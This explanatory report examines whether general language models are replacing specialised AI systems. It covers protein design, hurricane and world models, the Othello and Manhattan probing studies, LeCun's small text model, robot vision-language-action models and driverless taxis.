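Work on hurricanes, and until recently on proteins, suggests that specialised networks are hard to replace. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) complicates this. OpenAI researchers asked general-purpose GPT-6 models to design new proteins that would attach to chosen targets, which is how many drugs work. Biologists usually use specialised models for this task. The GPT-6 models worked by reasoning about the problem and writing code.

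OpenAI then had proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs tested in a laboratory, and found evidence of binding for all five of its targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026), a summary of a news report in *Nature*. A rate of 11% can be useful, because a laboratory can test many designs at once and needs only a few that work. *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion* (Watson et al., 2023) reported that 19% of designs from a specialised system bound, also across five targets. The two figures can't show which system is better, because they come from different experiments and targets vary greatly in difficulty. But they suggest that a general model has come close to what a leading specialised one could do three years earlier.

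Specialised models also supplied some of the amino-acid sequences, which have to fold into the intended shape, and helped GPT-6.2 choose which candidates to make and test by screening out designs that looked unlikely to work. Screening can raise the success rate a great deal without changing the designs, so the 11% success rate reflects the whole system and is weak evidence of what GPT-6.2 can do alone.

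OpenAI had earlier made a small specialised model, GPT-4b micro, by taking a reduced version of GPT-4o and training it further, mostly on protein sequences. OpenAI found that larger models trained on more data improved predictably, as language models do, and that results kept improving with longer prompts, up to 64,000 tokens. Because this specialised model was built from a language model, it does not clearly support either side of the argument.

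OpenAI also warned that computer tests of protein models are often of limited value, because a better score may not mean a more useful protein. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) makes the related point that AI has brought major gains to biology more slowly than to mathematics and physics because progress in biology depends on laboratory work. Specialised and general models face this limit equally. An economist might say that AI's gains in biology depend on laboratories much as the electric motor's gains depended on factory buildings.

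### Google DeepMind changes its approach

Google DeepMind built AlphaFold and the hurricane model. In November 2026, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs the company day to day, explained its plans in an interview on its podcast. According to Schock (2026), in *Deepmind*, a summary of The Decoder's report on the interview, the company is replacing separate teams for single projects, such as AlphaFold or nuclear fusion, with one general approach for both science and products. Kavukcuoglu also said that agents now control part of the company's computing power, which they use to plan and evaluate experiments for the next Gemini model.

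Google had already disbanded the AlphaFold team. 凤凰网科技's *专注Gemini 谷歌解散AI系统AlphaFold团队* (2026), a Chinese account of a July *Financial Times* report, includes an explanation from Pushmeet Kohli, who leads the company's scientific work. Kohli said that for nine years each project had pursued one clear goal within a great scientific challenge. He said the priority now is to build Gemini-powered systems that help scientists and eventually automate part of their research.

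Google may have had reasons for the breakup other than deciding that a general model predicts proteins better than a specialised one. AlphaFold had largely finished what it set out to do. Moult told Randolph that the breakup was "not surprising" and summed up the company's position as "What's the next mission?" Google was also competing with OpenAI and Anthropic for programmers. 凤凰网科技 reported that before John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic, he had moved to a team that was trying to catch up with both companies in coding.

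Google DeepMind has also kept making specialised models. On 11 November, the same month as Kavukcuoglu's interview, it announced AlphaGenome 2, which predicts how DNA sequences and changes in them affect different types of human cell (Dotson, 2026, *Google DeepMind releases new advanced robotics AI model*). Some of the AlphaFold researchers had moved to genomics, enzyme design and fusion, and others to Gemini projects. So the company seems to have changed how it organises its researchers more than the kinds of model it is willing to build.

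Google DeepMind's senior staff differ somewhat in how they describe the future of specialisation. Logan Kilpatrick presents Gemini Omni as a single model built to replace several systems, according to Sequoia Capital. Oriol Vinyals thinks some fields may still need specialisation even as general models improve. "Was it worth it to solve protein folding? Absolutely," he told The Decoder, and he suggested asking the same question about other fields.

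### Will general models replace specialised ones, or use and build them?

Language models have replaced specialised systems in some fields, including translation and competition mathematics. Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad with two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. A year later it reached gold-medal standard with a version of Gemini that worked in ordinary language. Both fields suit language models because the problems and answers are already text.

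Language models are less suited to weather and molecules, where the useful data are measurements on a grid or positions in space, and converting them to words would be wasteful. Specialised models are also much cheaper to use repeatedly. If a general model used a dollar of computing on each of AlphaFold's 200 million predictions, the total cost would be $200 million. Scientists often need an answer for every known protein, or 50 forecasts of the same storm. A small network that does one calculation well is the sensible tool for that, even though a general model may be better at reasoning about the problem.

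A capable agent can call the small network as a tool, though, and may also be able to build one. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its wider release in 2026. The group's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says the model excelled at reproducing published biological AI tools and at carrying out protein-design workflows. Reproducing a tool is easier than inventing one, because somebody has already shown that the method works. Even so, this is close to Drexler's service of developing new services, except that a general model provides it.

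If that continues, there could be many more specialised models than there are today. Only problems as important as protein folding justify a model that takes a team of experts several years to build, but if an agent can build one in a week, a single laboratory could have a model for the one enzyme it studies. Language models would then be central because they did much of the designing, while a large share of the scientific predictions would come from networks that don't generate language. A lack of data would still limit this. AlphaFold depended on decades of measurements by thousands of laboratories, and in a field without such a collection, an agent couldn't train a similar model until somebody made the measurements.

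Experiments could show how much each kind of model contributes. OpenAI could repeat its protein study twice, once without the specialised models and once with them but with a much weaker language model in charge. If the success rate fell sharply only in the first case, GPT-6.2 would look like a convenient way to operate other people's tools. A sharp fall only in the second case would suggest that the specialised models were useful but secondary. A third experiment could ask agents to build a new hurricane model from the same weather records as Google DeepMind's and test the two against each other over a full season.

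## Can models trained mostly on text learn how the physical world works?

Text contains a lot of information about how the physical world works. A network can better predict what follows "the cup rolled off the table and" if it has learned that cups fall and that china breaks on tiles but may survive a carpet. Experiments can show how much physics a model can learn from text, which LeCun's count of the bytes that reach a child's eyes couldn't do. But these experiments are hard to run on today's leading models, which have also learned from pictures.

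### How pictures get into a model

A transformer works on vectors, which are lists of numbers. For text, it looks up a vector for each token. For a picture, software cuts the image into small squares called patches, and a learned layer turns each patch into a vector. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, used a typical small image encoder of this kind. It divides a picture of 224 × 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. Each patch holds 768 colour values, three for each pixel, and the encoder turns them into a vector of 384 numbers. It also adds information about where each patch was, because otherwise the network couldn't tell how the patches were arranged.

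Each patch in a video also has a time. At one frame per second and 196 patches per frame, an hour of video contains about 700,000 patches, so developers usually skip frames or compress them.

Developers can attach a ready-made image encoder to a language model. LLaVA, a captioning model that Balestriero and LeCun relied on, joins an encoder called CLIP to a language model with eight billion parameters. A connecting layer learns to convert the encoder's vectors into ones that the language model can use alongside words. This takes relatively little training because both large parts already exist, but the language model receives only the information that the encoder keeps from the picture. Developers can instead train one network on text, images and sound from the start, as Google does with Gemini.

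When a network is trained on text, pictures and other data together from the start, "language model" describes its output but only part of its training data. If such a model correctly predicts how a stack of boxes will topple, outsiders can't tell whether it learned this from books or from pictures. The clearest evidence about what models can learn from text therefore comes from small networks whose training data researchers control completely.

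### Finding a board inside a network

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares and flipping each other's discs. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a small GPT-style network trained only on lists of moves. It learned to make legal moves without being shown a board or told the rules. It might have memorised which moves tend to follow which, or it might have kept track of the board.

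To find out, the researchers used a probe, a small second network that reads the numbers inside the first one partway through a game and learns to name the contents of each square. The simplest kind is linear:

scores = W × activations

In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), the activations are 512 numbers from one layer of the network. W is a table of learned weights that turns them into 192 scores, one for each of three options per square. The probe's answer for each square is the option with the highest score.

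Linear probes did badly in the original study, and only a more powerful probe could read the board. This left doubt about whether the network itself represented the board, because a powerful probe might compute it from traces of the moves. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the linear probes had failed because the network records each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, so its label for a black disc changes every turn. A linear probe trained to label squares "mine", "yours" or "empty" could read the board.

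The board might be readable from the network's activations even if the network doesn't use it to choose moves. To test this, the researchers edited the activations to represent a different position, and the network's predicted moves changed to fit. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats this result as confirmation that the internal board helps to cause the moves. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models, including versions of LLaMA and Qwen. They matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy and found that different models had learned similar features.

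So a network that only predicts sequences can build a model of the process that produces them. But Othello is an easy case because its rules are exact and the list of moves fully determines the board. A written description of a kitchen, by contrast, leaves out nearly everything in it.

### Lost in Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) moved closer to the physical world by training networks on directions for taxi rides through Manhattan. Their data included 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street, and each example gave a start, a destination and a series of turns such as "N" or "SW". The networks learned to give a valid next turn nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map that the networks' directions implied, it contained streets at impossible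 angles and flyovers that don't exist. The networks' route-finding also broke down when the researchers forced them to take detours.

Vafa and colleagues use a variant of Connect 4 to explain how a network can score well with a poor map. Suppose players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000, until all are full. A program that picks columns at random, without using any information about the board, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full. The researchers therefore tested longer sequences. For example, two routes that end at the same corner with the same destination should allow the same onward journeys, but the taxi networks often allowed different ones.

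Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside one of these networks and found a very accurate map, although the earlier result had looked like strong evidence that the networks had no real map. They could read the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections. They also found a "goal compass", a set of activations that records the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the network still made legal turns but became much worse at reaching distant places.

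The network's main problem was losing track of its location. It stores thousands of intersections in few dimensions, so their patterns overlap. On long and unusual rides, the signal for the current intersection weakens and the pattern for another can take over. The network then makes a turn that would be legal elsewhere. The detour test forced it to take its least likely legal turn three-quarters of the time, and it made an illegal move on 25.6% of rides. Strengthening the position signal or removing the interference fixed much of the problem.

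The signal weakened partly because rides in the training data typically began nine moves from their destination, while in one of the tests the start and destination were typically 32 moves apart. The taxi study is therefore good evidence that a network with an accurate map can still be unreliable, but weak evidence that prediction can't teach a map. The re-analysis mainly covers a network trained on random walks all over the city, and networks trained only on efficient routes may have learned worse maps.

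### Do text and vision models come to agree?

Researchers can also compare a text model with a model that learned from pictures. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which is that models trained on different kinds of data converge as they grow. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) describes them as converging on a shared statistical model of the reality behind the data.

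The usual test takes about a thousand pictures with captions. The vision model turns each picture into a vector and the language model does the same for each caption. For each pair, researchers find the ten pictures most similar to the picture and the ten captions most similar to the caption, and count how many belong to the same pairs:

agreement = average of (shared neighbours ÷ 10)

If a picture of a dog on a beach and its caption have all the same neighbours, that pair scores 1. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01 by chance. The test compares only which items are close together, so the two models don't have to use their vectors the same way.

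Stronger language models tend to agree more with vision models, but two later studies qualify this finding. After correcting for the effect of model size on such measures, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that models still agreed about close neighbours, but found little evidence that the overall arrangement of their vectors was converging. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that the trend continues in newer language models if the captions are clean and informative. Even so, a text model and a vision model agree far less than two models of the same kind do.

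### LeCun's small text model

Balestriero and LeCun posted their paper on 29 October 2026. They used the agreement test above, with a vision model called DINOv2 as the standard. The French news site Numerama reported the result as a broader claim, that a small model trained on good data represents the world better than one 660 times larger (Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*).

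Their text model, which has 109 million parameters, shared about 1.8 of every ten neighbours with DINOv2 (a score of 0.184). Qwen2.5-72B, a language model 660 times larger, shared about 1.5 (0.154). Qwen2.5-72B dates from 2024, and the comparison didn't include the leading models of 2026.

The small model used LeCun's joint-embedding method, which here trained it to give similar vectors to different descriptions of the same scene. A network that predicts the next token instead learns to link the start of a document to its continuation. The two parts share an author's style as well as a subject, and Balestriero and LeCun argue that the network uses up capacity on style, which has no counterpart in a picture. Their best evidence compares two networks that were nearly the same except for the training method. A network of the same size, trained on the same texts to predict the next token, scored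 only 0.111. The joint-embedding model reached about that score with 42 times fewer training samples.

However, the small model's training required texts grouped by the picture they describe, and that grouping is already information about the visual world. In the largest experiment, two of the three texts for each picture came from LLaVA, which was given the picture as input. In a smaller experiment, the score fell from 0.107 to 0.060 when the researchers replaced LLaVA's captions with a paraphrase made from text alone. They acknowledge that their comparison with large language models depends on LLaVA's captions. But the grouping doesn't explain the whole advantage, because in another experiment a next-token model's score hardly changed when they gave it pairs of captions for the same picture.

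A high score shows that two models sort scenes in similar ways, which is only a small part of understanding the scenes. Both models could place "a glass at the edge of a table" close to "a glass in the middle of a table", even though the glass at the edge is more likely to fall if someone knocks the table. If both ignore that difference, they still count as agreeing. DINOv2 has its own blind spots, so a model can agree with it and still be wrong. The paper's theory also explicitly excludes the joint-embedding models that predict the results of actions, which LeCun wants to use for planning.

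The paper is good evidence that predicting the next token is an inefficient way to learn how scenes resemble one another. Language models still scored well above chance, so it doesn't show that they can't learn this. One result also counts slightly against LeCun's view, because a model that had never received an image came closer to DINOv2 than any other text model in the comparison. Text can evidently carry a lot of visual structure, at least when a system that can process images has written much of it.

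### What the best models still misread

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to answer all four variants correctly four times each. The best model on this stricter test, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. Astra did hardly any better with four chances at a question than with one, so it mostly failed the same questions every time.

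About 73% of wrong answers came from errors of visual perception, such as misjudging a position or miscounting objects. More reasoning did little to fix them. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score for consistent answers from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematics and step-by-step procedures, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. This is probably because the model can reason only about the information from the picture that its vectors contain. If they don't record which of two overlapping keys is on top, more reasoning won't recover it. The models also had no tools, so they couldn't enlarge part of an image.

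The researchers kept only questions that at least one of a group of earlier models had failed, so these questions are not a fair sample of everyday ones. People got 90.8% of the original questions in the final set right on one attempt, below the best models' scores. But people and models made different mistakes. In the larger pool of candidate questions, people were most accurate on vision, the models' weakest area. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses in models on 2,876 visual questions that ordinary people can reliably answer.

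A model can also see badly without misunderstanding physics. For example, it may miscount mugs but still know what happens when someone drops one. Only four of the 136 groups of questions in Humanity's First Exam test physical concepts such as gravity and whether hidden objects still exist.

### Simulating a room and simulating a computer

Predicting what happens next, as a world model must, is a harder test of physical knowledge than describing a picture. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* introduces a model that turns a description or an image into a scene with sound that a user can explore. While it runs, the user can move the camera, change the weather or add characters by typing. A game engine would calculate a rolling ball's movement from equations that people wrote. In Google's *Ask a Techspert*, a researcher explained that Google's world model has no such engine and produces the movement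 itself.

Genie 4 is more realistic than Genie 3 but supports only about a minute of continuous interaction, compared with a few minutes for Genie 3, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 generates interactive 3D worlds*. Objects and visual details can still change or drift as a simulation runs, and Genie 4 has trouble with several characters acting independently. Before its release, Google's researchers said world models were about as mature as language models had been in 2021, according to heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*.

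Genie 4 also depends on Gemini. Gemini Omni helps make the scenes look and behave realistically, while other Gemini models interpret the user's requests and plan events. In a robotics demonstration, Gemini 4 Argon writes a detailed plan for a task. While the simulation runs, it sends each step to Genie 4 as a caption, and Genie 4 shows that step happening.

That arrangement could make the simulation a poor test of the plan. If the caption describes the robot lifting the cup, Genie 4 may show a successful lift even if a real gripper would have let it slip. In one of Google DeepMind's own examples, a robot arm drips liquid into a laboratory plate and sets off tiny electric sparks. This is fine for a film, but a robot trained in such a simulation could learn things that aren't true.

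The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) applies the same idea to computers, with a language model as the simulator. The model reads a description of a computer system, everything that has happened so far and an agent's latest action, and writes what the agent would see next:

next observation = f(setup, history, latest action)

The model learned to predict how software responds from more than ten million recorded interactions with terminals, search tools, phones, websites and other software. For example, when an agent runs a program that needs too much memory, the model estimates the size of the data and predicts the error message. It receives screens as accessibility trees, the written descriptions that software provides for screen readers, rather than as images. The Qwen Team found that agents improved more when they trained on both simulated and real systems than on real ones alone. Learning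 to predict how the systems respond also made a model better at using them.

Like GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games, this is good evidence against LeCun's claim that language models can't predict the consequences of actions, but both come from symbolic environments. A terminal prints exactly what happened and an accessibility tree describes what is on the screen, while a physical setting such as a kitchen provides no such descriptions.

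### Missing data or a limit of the design?

The visual errors look fixable without abandoning this kind of model. On the vision questions in Humanity's First Exam, GPT-6 Astra answered consistently 73.9% of the time and GPT-6.2 Astra 90.2%. Anthropic's Claude Fable went from 30.5% to 62.4% between versions 5.1 and 5.2. The companies haven't said what they changed, so better data may not be the whole explanation, but improvements this large make a fixed limit unlikely. The taxi network's failures also seem to come partly from a lack of data, since its training contained so few rides to distant places. Another cause is that it packs many places into a small space, which a larger network might not have to do.

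The case for a design problem is stronger when the data stayed the same and only the method changed, as in Balestriero and LeCun's comparison. But even that result shows slow learning, which developers have often made up for with more data. Genie 4's drift may also be a design problem, because a simulator needs a lasting record of what is behind the camera, but better memory could provide one without changing the rest of the model.

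Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* that human language builds on a model of the world that comes from moving about and handling things. AI developers often do the reverse, starting with language and attaching vision and action to it. The paper's main examples are brain circuits, including one that helps animals find their way around and also helps rats keep track of a changing musical pitch. These circuits show how evolution developed general abilities from movement, but a machine might develop them another way. The paper's point about action is harder to answer, because a learner that can push a cup finds out what pushing does, while one that only watches has to guess which of the things it saw caused the cup to move.

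Some physical knowledge is missing from text and video. The sentence "She twisted the lid off the jar" doesn't record how hard she gripped it, and a film of her hands shows only indirect signs of the force. Changing a model's design can't recover measurements that nobody made. Robots with sensors in their hands can measure grip force, but no collection of such recordings comes close to the web in size.

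## How much do robots depend on language models?

Recordings of robots are scarce, so developers usually start with a model already trained on other data. The most common choice is a language model that can also process images. Pezzulo and colleagues say developers choose language models because there is far more text than any other kind of data. But most robots in use today don't use language models. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in factories worldwide in 2024, and most of them repeat movements that engineers programmed. Language models matter for newer robots meant to handle unfamiliar objects and follow instructions in ordinary language.

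### From an instruction to a movement

Suppose someone tells a robot arm to put a mug on a shelf. Software turns the robot's camera images into vectors, adds the tokens of the instruction and passes everything to a pretrained vision-language model. The model then has to produce a movement, rather than the sentence about the mug it would write in a chatbot. The movement specifies how far the gripper should travel in each direction, how much it should turn and whether it should close.

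Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, wrote movements as tokens. It divided the range of each quantity into 256 steps:

token number = round(255 × (movement − lowest) / (highest − lowest))

If one command can move the gripper up to 10 centimetres left or right, each token covers about 0.8 millimetres, and a movement of 3 centimetres to the right becomes token 166. The network learns to predict these tokens just as it learned to predict words. Most of its examples come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through a task while a computer records the camera images and the movements.

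A vision-language model needs little alteration to control a robot. *VLA-0* (2025) describes a robot controlled by an unmodified model that writes each movement as whole numbers separated by spaces. After training only on recordings of the benchmark tasks, the model could beat specialised methods that learn movements from scratch.

But writing tokens one at a time is slow, and a robot folding a shirt may need 50 commands a second. In 2024, the San Francisco start-up Physical Intelligence gave its model π0 a smaller network called an action expert, which produces up to a second of movement at once. *Think Like a World Model, Act Like a VLA* (2026) describes how the action expert draws on the vision-language model's internal activations at every layer. It learns by a method called flow matching, in which a program mixes a recorded movement A with random numbers ε:

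mixture = t × A + (1 − t) × ε

Here t is between 0 and 1. The action expert receives the mixture and the current scene, and learns to output A − ε, the direction from the random numbers to the real movement. When the robot acts, the network starts from fresh random numbers and follows that direction in a few small steps. Different random numbers can lead to different movements, so if people in the recordings sometimes passed an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, the robot can pick one side instead of averaging the two and hitting the obstacle.

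### From RT-2 to Gemini Robotics 2.5

RT-2 gave early evidence that knowledge from the web could help a robot. Google DeepMind ran about 6,000 trials comparing it with RT-1, an older model that wasn't built from a vision-language model. In unfamiliar situations, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for RT-1. It could pick up a toy dinosaur when someone asked for the extinct animal, although the robot recordings it was trained on didn't cover extinction. The web data gave RT-2 new ways to apply the movements in those recordings but didn't add any new movements.

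Later models extended this to new places and new machines. In 2025, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini Robotics 1.5 could transfer motions learned on one robot to another without separate training for each. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) reports that its successor can adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot, typically from fewer than 200 examples. Gemini Robotics 2 can also make Apollo 2, a humanoid from Apptronik, walk to a table, pick up a watering can and put it on a shelf, though Parada concedes that the robots need to move faster.

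Gemini Robotics 2 splits the work between two models. A vision-language model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, handles conversation with people, plans the steps and tracks progress, while a vision-language-action model turns each step into movements. A job can last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. Such a robot depends on language models in two ways, because the network that moves the arm was developed from one and another directs it during the job.

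AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI* cites a December 2026 *Financial Times* report that the Chinese language-model companies DeepSeek and Moonshot were also moving into models for robots.

### What the newest robots can do

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November 2026, after testing it on more than 200 real tasks. The table shows some of the success rates in 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), a Chinese report on the release.

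| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Taking down a hanging cup and putting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Untying a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hanging up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
| Folding trousers | 0% | 40% |

These are laboratory results, and they are uneven. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, advertises "human-level dexterity", which is hard to reconcile with failing to fold trousers 60% of the time. Small differences between tasks can change the success rate a lot. *Gemini Robotics 2*, a summary of the July model's results by the software company Labellerr, lists 92% for unscrewing a light bulb but 36% for screwing one in, presumably because the thread has to line up first. The same model picked objects up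 from a shelf 76% of the time but from the floor only 46%.

The most realistic test of Gemini Robotics 2.5 took place on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. An Apollo 2 robot moved metal brackets from bulk bins into containers in the order the line needed them. It succeeded 96% of the time, but 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind didn't disclose the number of trials, how long the task took or how fast the line was running. With only 50 trials, 48 successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 87% to 99%. If the rate is 96% for each bracket, the robot would fill a container of ten without a mistake only 66% of the time.

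Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, said the robot needed only a few weeks of extra training and its performance fell very little when it moved to the real line. This is encouraging because factories differ from laboratories in their lighting, clutter and parts. But the companies describe the project as a proof of concept, so it is not yet evidence of sustained commercial use.

Some humanoids have worked for longer at narrower jobs. The robot maker Figure reported in November 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina, over about 1,250 hours. Agility Robotics said that month that its robot Digit had moved more than 100,000 containers at a warehouse in Georgia. These reports show that a robot can repeat one job for months. The Gemini tests covered a wide range of skills, but only over short periods, and no company has yet shown a robot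 that can use such a range of skills for months.

### The same robot without pretraining

Comparing RT-2 with RT-1 can't isolate the effect of language, because the two models also differed in size and design. In a cleaner test, *VLM4VLA* (2026) built robot controllers from three vision-language models and trained each one twice on the same robot data, once starting from the pretrained weights and once from random ones.

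The pretrained versions did about two to four times as well as the versions trained from scratch. On CALVIN, a simulated test in which a robot arm attempts five tasks in a row in an unfamiliar setting, the pretrained versions completed 3.5 to 4.1 tasks on average, compared with 1.1 to 1.8 for the others. On Simpler-Bridge, another simulated test, they succeeded 47% to 55% of the time, compared with 14.5% to 18.2%.

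That is strong evidence that pretraining helps, but the models had learned from images and text together, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from language. Training from scratch is also hard for a network with billions of parameters, and a smaller one designed for limited data might have lost less performance. The researchers found that a vision-language model's general ability was a poor predictor of how well it would control a robot, and that its visual part limited performance more than its language part did.

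Other experiments suggest that language helps most when it is tied to what a camera sees. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) describes GroundingPI, a study that kept the action expert, the robot data and the training budget the same and changed only the pretrained model. A grounding model, which has learned to find the object that a phrase refers to, performed best in every unfamiliar setting. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization*, found that the original pretrained model contributed substantially to a robot's performance. Adjusting all its weights before robot training gave less reliable results than training a small set of added ones, probably because heavy retraining overwrites knowledge the robot could have used.

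*LA4VLA* (2026) instead removes camera images from the first stage of training, in which a model learns from instructions paired with robot positions and movements. After the same later training with images, this model succeeded more often than one that had skipped the first stage and one whose first stage had included images. The link between words and movements therefore seems worth learning by itself. But a model couldn't have learned it from ordinary text, since the data included measurements of a moving robot.

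A robot may also need much less of the language model than it starts with. AIAIAI.FYI reports that Multiverse Computing, a company that compresses AI models, shrank π0.5 by 60%. One of the smaller versions scored 30.8% on a public benchmark called MolmoSpaces, where the original scored 20.5%. This suggests that a robot can do without much of its original network, though it doesn't show whether the removed parts handled language. The low scores also show that a model that works in its developer's demonstrations can fail most of the time on someone else's test.

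### How much robot experience is there?

LeCun estimates that a person would need 400,000 years to read a large model's training text, which is about 1.2 billion hours at eight hours a day. Physical Intelligence trained π0 on roughly 10,000 hours of robot recordings. Generalist AI, another start-up, reported 270,000 hours of manipulation data in November 2025 and said it was adding 10,000 a week. The 270,000 hours are still less than one four-thousandth of the reading time. The gap would be large on almost any measure, though an hour of reading is hardly equivalent to an hour of folding laundry.

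Despite the shortage of data, investors put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots in the first eleven months of 2026, according to *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The founders of Dexory, which makes a warehouse robot, told Lichtenberg that a lack of data had left AI for the physical world "a thousand percent" behind digital AI.

Teleoperation gives exactly the data a robot needs, but each hour of data takes an hour of a person's time. A thousand robots recording for eight hours every day would take about 400 years to collect 1.2 billion hours, and a hundred thousand robots would take about four. Developers therefore want to sell robots as soon as they are useful for anything, so that customers' robots can collect data while they work. Nobody knows whether robots need 1.2 billion hours of data. Gemini Robotics 2 can learn to control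 a new body from 200 examples because it has already learned a lot from other robots and from the web.

Simulation can produce training data much faster than people can record demonstrations. In 2025, Nvidia generated 780,000 simulated movements in 11 hours, the equivalent of 6,500 hours of demonstrations. It reported that adding them to real recordings improved the performance of GR00T N1, its model for humanoid robots, by 40%. Simulators model walking well because they mostly have to calculate how rigid limbs push against the ground. They are less accurate with cloth, wet dishes and loose screws.

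Language models can now help build the simulations. According to 智东西, Gemini 4 Argon made realistic copies of scenes from pictures and generated thousands of practice sessions for Gemini Robotics 2.5. It also examined videos of failed attempts, inferred what had gone wrong, and tested fixes in simulation and on real robots. If language models speed up robot training in this way, they could be central in the causal sense even for a robot whose own network contains no part of a language model.

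Video of people is plentiful, but it doesn't show how hard they grip or which commands would make a robot do the same thing. Researchers are therefore collecting footage from cameras that people wear while they work, and *EgoStudy* (2026) examines how adding more of this footage affects robot models. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, argued in a 2025 essay that simulation and human video can supplement real robot data but can't replace it. He reasons that a powerful model also learns to tell the substitute from the real data, so less of what it learns carries over to real robots. Whether that will remain true as simulations improve is an open question.

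### Robots that predict video first

Some developers build robot models from a video generator instead of a vision-language model. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of both kinds, calls the result a world-action model. It repeats the main argument for the switch, that a vision-language model learned about objects from still pictures and captions, so it learns physics only from robot recordings. *ZimaBlue* (2026) similarly argues that a robot built on a vision-language model may have learned what to do without learning how its actions will change the scene. A video generator has at least been trained on film of things falling, bending and spilling.

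One way to use it has two steps. From the current camera picture and an instruction, the generator predicts a short film of the robot succeeding. A second network then works out which movements would take the robot from each frame to the next:

movement = g(present frame, predicted next frame)

Newer systems predict the video and the robot's movements together. Nvidia's DreamZero, which has 14 billion parameters, does this and is built on a model that turns a still picture into video. In February 2026, Nvidia reported that DreamZero did more than twice as well as leading vision-language-action models on new tasks and in new surroundings. Nvidia ran the test itself, but these are the kinds of situations where knowledge of physics should help most. 1X, which makes a humanoid robot for homes, uses a video model in a similar way. LeCun's AMI Labs also wants robots to predict the results of their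 actions, but as embeddings rather than images.

*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) gives another reason to separate prediction from choice. A system that has learned how its actions change the world can reuse that knowledge for a new task just by changing the goal, while one that has learned only which movement to make has to learn again.

The drawback is that generating video takes a lot of computing, so the robot may react too slowly to something like a falling cup. *W2A* (2026) avoids this delay by using the video model only during training, to teach a faster network. The robot then runs that network alone.

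The two approaches are also merging. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) reports controlled experiments in which adding prediction to a vision-language-action model clearly improved performance, especially on long tasks and with moving objects. *World Pilot* (2026) notes that Physical Intelligence, which began with vision-language models, now guides π0.7 with predicted pictures of the next subgoal. These results support LeCun's view that robots should predict consequences, but they don't show that language models are a useless starting point, since several of the experiments added prediction to one.

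### Self-driving cars

Driverless taxis, the most widely used robots that operate among the public and make their own decisions, reached the market without language models. Alphabet's Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released. Its cars relied on neural networks trained on driving data, along with laser scanners, radar, detailed maps and a great deal of conventional software.

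By February 2026, Waymo was giving more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas and planned to expand to over 20 more cities that year, including London and Tokyo. The Chinese company Baidu had reached 250,000 driverless rides a week by the end of October 2025. In January 2026, Tesla began offering some rides in Austin without a safety monitor in the car.

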